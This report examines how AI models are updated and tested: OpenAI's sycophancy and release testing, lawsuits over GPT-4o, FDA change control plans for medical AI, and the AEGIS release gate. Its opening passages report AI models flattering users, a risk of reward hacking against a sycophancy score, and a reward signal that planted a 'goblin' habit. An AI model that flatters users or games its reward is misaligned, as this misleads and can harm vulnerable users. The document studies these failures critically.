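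OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes the offline result less independent because of the risk of reward hacking. The results from real traffic are better evidence, though OpenAI called them preliminary. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, agreed in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but thought its sycophancy "still isn't great".

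Later tests focused more on emotional harm. In October 2025, OpenAI added an evaluation of emotional reliance to its release tests after working with more than 170 mental health experts. For GPT-5.5 Instant, in 2026, it used simulated users who try to draw out bad answers over long conversations, which can reveal problems that a single reply would not. Mowshowitz objected in *GPT 5.5*, a review of the main GPT-5.5 model's system card, that its mental health measures track only whether an answer broke OpenAI's policies, which ordinary flattery may not do.

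OpenAI faced much the same dilemma in August 2026 as it had in 2025. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, reports a statistically significant regression in simulated conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol responded acceptably 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so unacceptable responses were three times as common. OpenAI launched it anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy after the launch.

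OpenAI had better grounds for launching this time. The online experiments measured bad responses directly, whereas the 2025 tests measured what users liked. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the May 2026 version, which scored 85.2%. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and an online experiment can easily miss a change in something rare. The card does not give the experiment's size. Under the 2025 rule, a warning like this can block a launch but does not have to. Explaining the discrepancy before launch would have been safer.

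The same card reports no separate sycophancy test, although OpenAI may still run one internally. OpenAI keeps its promise about communication fairly well in the card, which covers an incremental update, refers readers to the release notes for an earlier one and discloses several regressions. Outsiders have less evidence about the internal rules. In July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

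The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The goblins as a second test

OpenAI's goblin problem shows the new approach applied to a mostly harmless habit. The company first measured the habit in November 2025 and did not find it especially alarming. It traced the cause only after GPT-5.4, when employees and users noticed a bigger increase.

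OpenAI narrowed down the cause by dividing ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. Staff then used Codex to compare training outputs with and without the creature words, which led them to the reward signal for that personality.

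OpenAI had reused some of the model's own outputs as examples for later training, so a habit that began with the reward could continue without it. The company therefore had to filter its training data as well. The search also turned up too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, but OpenAI relied on its prompt instruction instead of holding the model back for retraining. That was proportionate for an odd figure of speech, but it would be a poor response to a habit of validating delusions. A reviewer therefore has to judge both whether a strange behaviour is real and how much harm it could do.

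### Lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

Sycophancy has since become a legal issue. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy. Eight states sued the company in October, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

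Families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. One suit, over the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, accuses the company of deliberately cutting short its safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Asianet Newsable dates his death to April 11, 2025, two weeks before the HH update, so that update cannot have contributed to it. OpenAI had already released GG, the March version. In court, OpenAI argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, that the chatbot had not caused his death and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).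 The family's lawyer said this did not answer the claim that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) does not mention the April update. The company's fullest public account of the update is still the one from May 2, 2025, in which OpenAI admits that the launch was a mistake and that such behaviour can raise mental health concerns, but does not accept responsibility for any particular injury. California's Judicial Council has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on December 1, 2026 that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

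## Medical AI in the United States: updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so a significant change generally needs a new application. A maker of medical AI therefore cannot retrain its model and ship the result a few hours later, the way Cursor does. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

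Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count 53,315 supplements that makers had filed by the end of 2024 for changes to 1,678 devices on the strictest route, or about 32 per device. But leaving a model unchanged can also harm patients, because hospitals, scanners and patients change. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, give the example of a widely used sepsis-prediction model that performed much worse in a new hospital than earlier reports had suggested.

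The FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to deal with both problems. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the maker reviews each planned update itself and can make it without the cost and delay of another application.

### From a 2019 proposal to the 2025 guidance

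In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA first proposed approving updates in advance. A maker would list its expected changes in one document and describe its methods in another, called the algorithm change protocol. It could then deploy updates without further FDA intervention. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) pointed out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the FDA's paper gave no specific designs or requirements for the protocol, which left open how strict it had to be.

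Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. The law lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes made under a plan and require a notification if the device stops working as intended. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The current text still covers when a change needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

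The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker must follow it. The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes that a maker defined in advance, though Carvalho and colleagues find it much vaguer about which changes qualify.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data, to support more types of scanner, or to adapt the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. The maker cannot use a plan to change what the device is for. The plan also states how often the maker expects to update the device and whether every customer will get the same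 version. A hospital may get its own version if the maker explains which local conditions justify one.

Next comes the modification protocol, which has four components:

- Data management: where new data will come from, whether they represent the intended patients, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how the maker will keep test data away from its developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and how the maker will prevent overfitting.
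- Performance evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance. The maker compares the updated device with both the original version and the most recent one.
- Update procedure: how the update reaches users, what the maker tells them, how it monitors the device afterwards, and whether it has criteria for a rollback.

If an update fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and not release the update. If an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, the maker may test again. Retesting is fair when, for example, a technical fault has spoiled the test, but allowing it also gives a company with a disappointing result a reason to look for such a fault.

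The plan ends with an impact assessment, in which the maker compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, and explains how its tests will control the risks. The assessment also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This is relevant to OpenAI's April 2025 update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An assessment written in advance may still miss some interactions, so the maker also has to test the whole device after combining the changes.

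The FDA addresses some of the same issues as an ethics review in these documents. It asks whether the data include enough people of different races, ages and sexes, how the maker will deal with bias from past inequalities in treatment, and whether data collection follows the rules that protect research subjects. It leaves most of the detail to the maker, because a test that suits skin-lesion software would make little sense for a ventilator.

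### Automatic updates and retraining triggers

A plan can cover updates that staff carry out and updates that the software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the software may change. It also advises makers to discuss such plans with its reviewers before applying. None of the FDA's six worked examples involves a device that retrains itself.

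The maker chooses what triggers retraining. The FDA suggests that the trigger could be the new data reaching a certain size, the maker observing drift, or a set period passing. A separate trigger can start the performance evaluation, such as a retrained model reaching a certain score on its tuning data. A plan can therefore allow frequent retraining while limiting how many versions reach the evaluation.

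Each trigger has a weakness. A calendar date may come long after performance has fallen, and a large batch of new data may arrive when the model needs no change. A drift trigger responds to a fall in performance, but only if somebody is monitoring the device in use. Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require makers of 510(k) devices to monitor them after release. The FDA does expect monitoring from makers that have an update plan, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in practice.

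Outsiders cannot easily check which triggers companies have chosen. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, an April 2026 preprint, examined the public summaries of 34 radiology devices with plans. None of the summaries mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a drift trigger for retraining. The full plans may contain both, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but a hospital choosing between two products would not know whether they do.

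### Changes outside the plan

Before releasing an update, the maker has to ask whether the plan lists the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If both answers are yes, it documents the change and goes ahead. If the change is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new application. If the change is on the list but the maker departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new application too. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

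| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with little or no loss of sensitivity | A claim to predict that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
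| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs in the same images |

In the monitor example where the update needs a new application, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity and finds that it can now also predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no method for testing these predictions, so the maker cannot advertise the new ability without going back to the FDA.

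If a company departs from its authorised plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. A company can apply to change its plan. The FDA then focuses on the new parts and does not intend to re-examine updates already released in line with the old plan.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when the scans are inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues,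 2026) describes how the company used that plan for version 2.

IMVARIA made one planned change. Version 1 used only the CT images. Version 2 adds another neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The system combines the results of the two networks, but uses version 1 if any of the extra information is missing. IMVARIA trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one, so version 2 learned nothing from version 1's use in hospitals. This update to a frozen model shows how a plan works in practice, but not how one would handle continual learning.

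The company had to show that version 2 was non-inferior, meaning no worse than version 1 by more than a margin fixed in advance. Let *d* be the new version's true performance minus the old one's, and let δ be the margin. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin:

*d* ≤ −δ

The new version passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for *d* is above −δ. IMVARIA's protocol set δ at 10 percentage points. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases.

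| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of IPF patients identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity: share of other patients correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Both lower limits are well above −10, so version 2 passed. The results are good evidence that the update did not make Fibresolve much worse on patients like these, but they do not establish that it made the product better, because both intervals include zero. The percentages imply that each version flagged 63 patients as having IPF, and that 34 of version 1's flags were correct, compared with 37 of version 2's. A difference of three patients is too small to settle whether version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is modest and not statistically significant.

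A margin of 10 points is generous for a device with a sensitivity of 41%, because a version that found almost a quarter fewer IPF patients would still have been within it. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity in this group was 31.0%. Oddly, this method allows later updates a larger loss if the original study was smaller, because the interval is wider. The protocol also set fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, and version 2's confidence intervals were above both.

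Some of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA, which had a commercial interest in the result. The company had at least committed to the margin in a protocol that the FDA authorised, which made it harder to choose a convenient test afterwards. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the study cannot show how version 2 performs on today's scanners. About 86% of the patients were White. If IPF was equally common in every group, only about 12 of the other patients had it, too few to reveal a drop in sensitivity among them. In patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the extra information did not help detect early disease.

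### How permitted losses accumulate

For version 2, the original version and the previous version were both version 1. From version 3 onwards, IMVARIA's choice of comparison will matter. If it compares each update only with the previous version, small losses can add up, as in the example of Cursor's editing rate.

Fibresolve's figures give an idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose the true sensitivity of each new version is 3 points lower than that of the one before, and every test has the same 10-point margin and the same precision as IMVARIA's. The table shows the approximate chance of passing under each comparison.

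| Update | Total loss since version 1 | Chance of passing against the last version | Chance of passing against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 6 points | 85% | 45% |
| 3 | 9 points | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 12 points | 85% | 1% |
| 5 | 15 points | 85% | Under 0.1% |

If each update is compared with the previous version, there is a 43% chance that all five updates pass, in which case sensitivity would fall from 41% to 26%. Comparing each update with version 1 would almost certainly stop the decline by the fourth update. Fibresolve's fixed minimum of 30% would also stop it, but only after the device had lost a substantial part of its sensitivity.

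Only a smaller margin or a fixed point of comparison limits the total loss across updates. Larger studies do not limit it. They make an update less likely to pass by luck, but they also make an update with a small, permitted loss more likely to pass.

Chance causes a separate problem when a maker tests many updates. In a test with a 5% error rate, an update that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing. If a maker puts 14 such updates through independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

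1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

An update with a larger loss is less likely to pass, so 51% is the worst case for 14 updates that should all fail. A company that updates its device once a year would take 14 years to run that many tests, while Cursor, at one update every five hours, would take less than three days.

### Bio-creep and approval policies

Drug researchers already knew about this kind of decline, which they call bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first. Feng and colleagues simulated several policies that a regulator might accept, to find out whether bio-creep would also affect medical software, where updates are much quicker and cheaper to produce.

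In the simulations, a maker regularly proposes a new model. One policy accepts every proposal and another accepts none. Under the remaining policies, a new model must be no more than 5 points worse than earlier models on either sensitivity or specificity, and better on at least one of them. These policies differ in which earlier models they use for the comparison. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of two simulations. In one, the maker's proposals gradually get worse. In the other, they improve for a while and then alternately decline and recover.

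| Policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Close to guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved model, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the simulation with worsening proposals, each model was 2.5 points worse than its predecessor on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the maker alternated which measure got worse. Each change looked like a reasonable trade. The policy of comparing each model with the last one allowed about nine updates, and the device lost around 7 points on both measures.

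Comparing each update only with the first model prevented that decline but failed in the mixed simulation. Once the device had improved well beyond the original, the maker could replace its current model with a much worse one that still beat the original. The policy approved more than 40 models, and performance rose and fell with the quality of the proposed models.

The FDA's advice to compare with both the original and the latest version should prevent the worst of both outcomes, but it still allows gradual decline. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 70% and improves to 80%. It could then lose 2 points at a time until it was back near 70%, since every version would be close to the last and at least as good as the first. Feng and colleagues did not simulate comparing with both versions. Their stricter policy prevents this decline by requiring a new model to match every model approved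 before it, including the best one.

That policy also limits errors from repeated testing by giving the maker a budget for wrong approvals, here an expected 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back once the test is more than 15 rounds old. In another version, the maker gets extra budget by proving that a model is better than the previous benchmark, so a company with real improvements can test more freely. AEGIS, another proposal for medical AI, also relies on fixed rules, but they allow an update to be put on hold.

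The extra caution delayed good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 75.3% under the strict policy and 77.1% when the maker compared each proposal only with the last model. Never updating was far worse, at 68.2%. The simulations therefore support updating under strict rules much more than keeping a device locked.

They also mostly assume that patients and medical practice stay the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing, the strict policy averaged 69%, slightly worse than the 71% for never updating. This is a serious limitation because drift is one of the main reasons to retrain. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between.

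### Testing on the same patients again

IMVARIA tested version 2 on the patients it had used to validate version 1. This saves a lot of time, because confirming a case of IPF can involve surgery and long follow-up. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis in this group was 213 days, whereas Cursor usually learns within an hour whether a user liked an edit.

The drawback is that developers gradually learn what a test set rewards, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team builds ten versions that are no better than the current one, tests them all on the same patients and keeps the one with the highest score. If the test were as precise as IMVARIA's study, that version would appear about 4 points more sensitive by chance alone, and the advantage would disappear on new patients.

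Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single planned change, and no patient was in both the training and test data, so there is no sign that IMVARIA selected its model in this way. They list testing both versions on the same patients as a limitation. This limitation will become more serious if the company tests a third version on the same 300 people, because its developers will have seen which cases the first two got wrong.

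Running both versions on the same patients was a clear strength of the study. The versions agreed on 96.7% of cases, so most of the random variation between patients cancelled out. If IMVARIA had tested each version on a separate group of the same size, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity would have been roughly −11 to +19 points, too wide to rule out a 10-point loss. The company could keep this advantage by running the old and new versions on the same new patients.

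The FDA asks makers who reuse test data to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about that data. Makers can hide the test cases from developers and report only whether an update has passed, or they can add new cases regularly. Carvalho and colleagues describe a cycle in which the maker builds a new test set from old and new data for each update. The policies that Feng and colleagues tested use only data collected after the maker has proposed a model, which is safer but slower.

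### Why few devices are retrained

Before the FDA authorised its first plan for an AI device, in the third quarter of 2023, companies rarely reported retraining. Wu and colleagues reviewed the approval documents of 416 AI devices up to July of that year and found that 101 had received at least one update. Only six devices, under 2% of the 416, reported retraining on new data. The most common update, in 55 devices, was a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. The true number of retrained devices may be higher, because another 22 reported unexplained changes to the model.

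Wu and colleagues also tested what retraining might achieve. They trained each model to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then tested it at the other two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from a new hospital.

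Retraining raised performance at the new hospital by 0.075 on average. A model from the National Institutes of Health gained the most, rising from 0.645 to 0.883 at a Boston hospital. But performance at the original hospital fell by 0.176 on average, more than twice the average gain. A model from the Boston hospital dropped from 0.878 to 0.610 on that hospital's patients. A maker that tested these updates only where it collected the new data would have seen an improvement every time.

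The losses are a case of catastrophic forgetting. They are probably larger than a careful maker would see, because Wu and colleagues retrained all the weights on the new hospital's images alone. They conclude that regulators should consider allowing different versions for different hospitals. A PCCP can include such local versions, but the maker then has to test and monitor each one, and a version may no longer suit a hospital whose patients change.

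PCCPs have made retraining easier, but few AI devices have one. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). A plan only permits updates, and a company that has one may never have used it.

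Uptake of these plans seems to be rising. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, and 22 of the 34 radiology devices in the April 2026 preprint received clearance in 2025. The counts are uncertain because the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for nine of those 34.

Researchers can only partly explain the low uptake. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained authorisation for their plans, so the process does not seem to shut out newcomers. They attribute the low uptake to unidentified barriers. Timing is probably one factor, since the final guidance arrived only in December 2024 and manufacturers have to prepare a plan before they apply.

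Wu and colleagues, writing before that guidance was final, put more weight on money. New data, expert labels and computing are expensive, and a company with few customers may not be able to pay for regular retraining. A plan removes the repeated applications, but the maker still has to do most of the testing and paperwork. Companies also have more to gain from a new feature, which they can advertise, than from a small improvement in accuracy, and many new features would fall outside a plan.

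The FDA has refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on medical images, from 510(k) review. Makers of that software will therefore need a plan if they want to release significant updates without a new application each time.

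## AEGIS: fixed rules for approving, holding or rejecting a retrained model

The FDA expects a company with a change plan to specify its tests in advance, but leaves the company to design them. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible design, a release-gate algorithm that should always produce the same decision about a retrained model when given the same measurements and thresholds. The researchers, most of them at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, tried it on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and on outlining brain tumours on scans. Both trials used existing data, and no hospital relied on the models.

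### The three modules

The first module manages the data and keeps three groups of patients apart:

- The training set grows with every round of retraining.
- The "Golden" set never changes, and AEGIS uses it only for testing.
- The "drifting" set is the newest batch of patients. AEGIS checks it for signs of change, then adds it to the training set.

The second module calculates accuracy, fairness and drift, and keeps a history of the results. The third compares the results with the thresholds and issues a decision. It also logs the measurements, the thresholds and the reason for each decision, so an auditor can see why a model was released.

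### The order of the checks

For each new sepsis model, AEGIS works down a list and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. **Safety failure.** If sensitivity on the Golden set is below 0.65, reject the model. The researchers took this floor from the average sensitivity of the early-warning scores that hospitals already use.
2. **Regression.** If sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below a fixed reference of 0.723, hold the model for clinical review. Specificity below 0.60 has the same effect.
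3. **Drift.** If the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or a combined score for fairness and explainability is too low, approve the model with conditions. Users get it, and the maker monitors it more closely.
4. **No problem found.** Approve the model. Afdideh and colleagues label this step "performance improvement", but a model can pass it without improving.

The reference is fixed at the sensitivity of the first approved model, which guards against bio-creep. This also makes the separate limit of 0.66 redundant, because any model below 0.708 is already more than 0.015 short of the reference.

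As in Feng and colleagues' simulations, comparing each retrained model with a fixed reference does not protect improvements made after the reference was set. One model in the sepsis trial reached a sensitivity of 0.824, and its successor could have dropped to 0.71 and still passed. The general description of AEGIS includes a rule against doing worse than the previous model, but the sepsis version leaves it out.

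### Why there is a separate alarm

When a new model fails an ordinary release gate, users stay with the old one, which may be unsafe if the patients have changed. AEGIS therefore produces a second output, an alarm about the model already in use. The alarm goes off if that model's sensitivity on the newest patients is below 0.65, if that sensitivity is at least 0.02 to 0.03 lower than on the Golden set, or if the drift score is above 0.90.

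| New model | No alarm about the old model | Alarm about the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Routine update | Update, and find out what has gone wrong |
| Fails | Keep the old model | Neither model is safe to rely on |

In the bottom-right case, a rollback will not help, and the maker may have to restrict use or involve the regulator.

The alarm's two sensitivity checks apply to the last fully approved model. If the maker has since released another model with conditions, the checks test a model that patients no longer depend on, at a time when monitoring is supposed to be closer.

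### What injury reports miss

US regulators have no equivalent alarm. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, in a dataset covering 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Two reports recorded deaths, and in both, the reporter said the device was not responsible. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had reported it.

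The main problem is that each report describes a single case, and fuller forms would not solve it. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but no individual result proves it, because a patient correctly given an 80% chance of disease still has a 20% chance of being healthy. Gradual decline is hard to see for the same reason. A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 72% misses 28 of every 100 cases. If sensitivity falls to 65%, it misses 35, and the seven extra cases look like the other 28. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may also ignore it, which nobody reports.

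Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report to the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. But measuring performance requires someone to establish the correct diagnoses. For software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists re-read a random selection of the cleared images. This would reveal missed disease even if no patient or doctor had complained.

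### How the drift score works

The drift score is the share of 34 measurements, such as vital signs and blood tests, whose distribution has changed. For each one, AEGIS runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of patients with a value of *x* or less. The test finds the largest gap between the new batch and the reference patients:

*D* = max |*F*_new(*x*) − *F*_ref(*x*)|

The measurement counts as shifted if a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance. With 34 tests, some would probably look significant by luck, so AEGIS applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, each test would need a p-value below about 0.0015.

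| Measurements shifted | Drift score | Effect on the new model | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Below 0.30 | None | None |
| 11 to 23 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Approval with conditions | None |
| 24 to 30 | 0.70 to 0.90 | None | None |
| 31 to 34 | Above 0.90 | None | Alarm |

The third row is odd because a batch with 20 shifted measurements leads to closer monitoring, while one with 27 leads to nothing unless another check fails. Afdideh and colleagues describe this gap as an intentional buffer that stops the system from switching back and forth between conditional approval and an alarm. But AEGIS can issue both at once, so it does not need the buffer. Extending conditional approval to every score above 0.30 would close the gap and leave the alarm unchanged.

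### Four rounds of the sepsis trial

The researchers trained 11 sepsis models, numbered 0 to 10, on intensive-care records. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved them all. The researchers designed the data for the later models to produce particular decisions from AEGIS. Those later tests can show whether the rules work as intended, but not how well AEGIS would detect an unplanned failure.

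| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Approve with conditions | No |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

In round 6, 14 of the 34 measurements had shifted. The new model found more sepsis than the reference model, but AEGIS attached conditions because the patients had changed.

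In round 7, the new model's sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference model's. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the drop to the second hospital's patients, who had joined the training set in the previous round. The Golden set contains 4,067 patients. If sepsis was as common among them as in the first training set, about 358 had it, and the new model missed roughly eight more of these cases than the reference model did. It also raised about 63 fewer false alarms. Both models had an AUC of 0.922, so they were equally good at ranking patients by risk, but the cut-off above which the new model predicted sepsis had moved. A clinical reviewer might therefore lower the cut-off instead of discarding the model.

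This was also a close decision. The researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients, and only 59% of the resamples led to clinical review.

The approval in round 8 does not follow the published rules. The model's sensitivity was lower than in round 7 and 0.026 below the reference, so step 2 should have held it for review. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, but do not define the term in the main article. They reported the same approval in their March 2026 preprint without mentioning a deferral.

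Perhaps an alarm about the old model suspends the comparison with the reference so that a replacement can be released sooner. That would make sense if the replacement performed better on the new data, but AEGIS judges a new sepsis model's accuracy only on the Golden set. The round 8 model's training data contained almost 21,000 records, only 100 of them extreme, and it may have performed as badly on extreme records as the old model. The researchers had created those records by multiplying the measurements by five and then shifting them further. In a real hospital, such values would suggest faulty equipment or a mix-up of units, which a new model would not fix.

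For round 10, the researchers reversed 80% of the sepsis labels and 30% of the others, and added random noise to the measurements. AEGIS correctly rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one. AUC fell only from 0.922 to 0.912, so a gate that relied on AUC alone could have approved a model that missed more than half of all sepsis cases.

The corrupted records stayed in the training set after the model was rejected, because in this trial every batch was added whatever the decision. They now made up 51% of the set, and the next model would have learned from them too. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers say that experts should review a batch before it joins the training set. A maker would need to enforce that review and have a way to remove a batch later.

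### A real change of hospital

Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on a difference they had not introduced themselves. They drew batches of patients from the original hospital and a second one, 100 from each hospital at every batch size, to see whether the score could distinguish them. In this test, AUC is the probability that a batch from the second hospital scores higher than one from the original hospital.

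| Patients per batch | AUC | Average score, second hospital | Batches detected at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital reached 0.30 at any size. That is encouraging, but a false-alarm rate as high as about 3% could still produce no false alarms in 100 batches.

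The hospitals differed by the same amount in every row, yet the average score rose almost fourteenfold because larger batches make smaller differences statistically significant. If the reference group is much larger than the batch, a measurement counts as shifted when *D* exceeds roughly 1.9/√*n*, where *n* is the number of patients in the batch. That cutoff is 0.38 for 25 patients and 0.085 for 500. It therefore takes larger differences to reach the 0.30 threshold at a small clinic than at a large hospital, and with a very large batch, an ordinary difference could produce a score in the gap above 0.70.

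Every batch of 100 patients from the second hospital scored higher than every batch of that size from the first, so a threshold lower than 0.30 would have separated them perfectly. At 0.30, a unit that admits 100 patients a month would need about five months of data for reliable detection. The maker could set a threshold for each batch size, or combine evidence from several small batches. The drift alarm, set at 0.90, never went off, even for batches made up entirely of patients from the second hospital.

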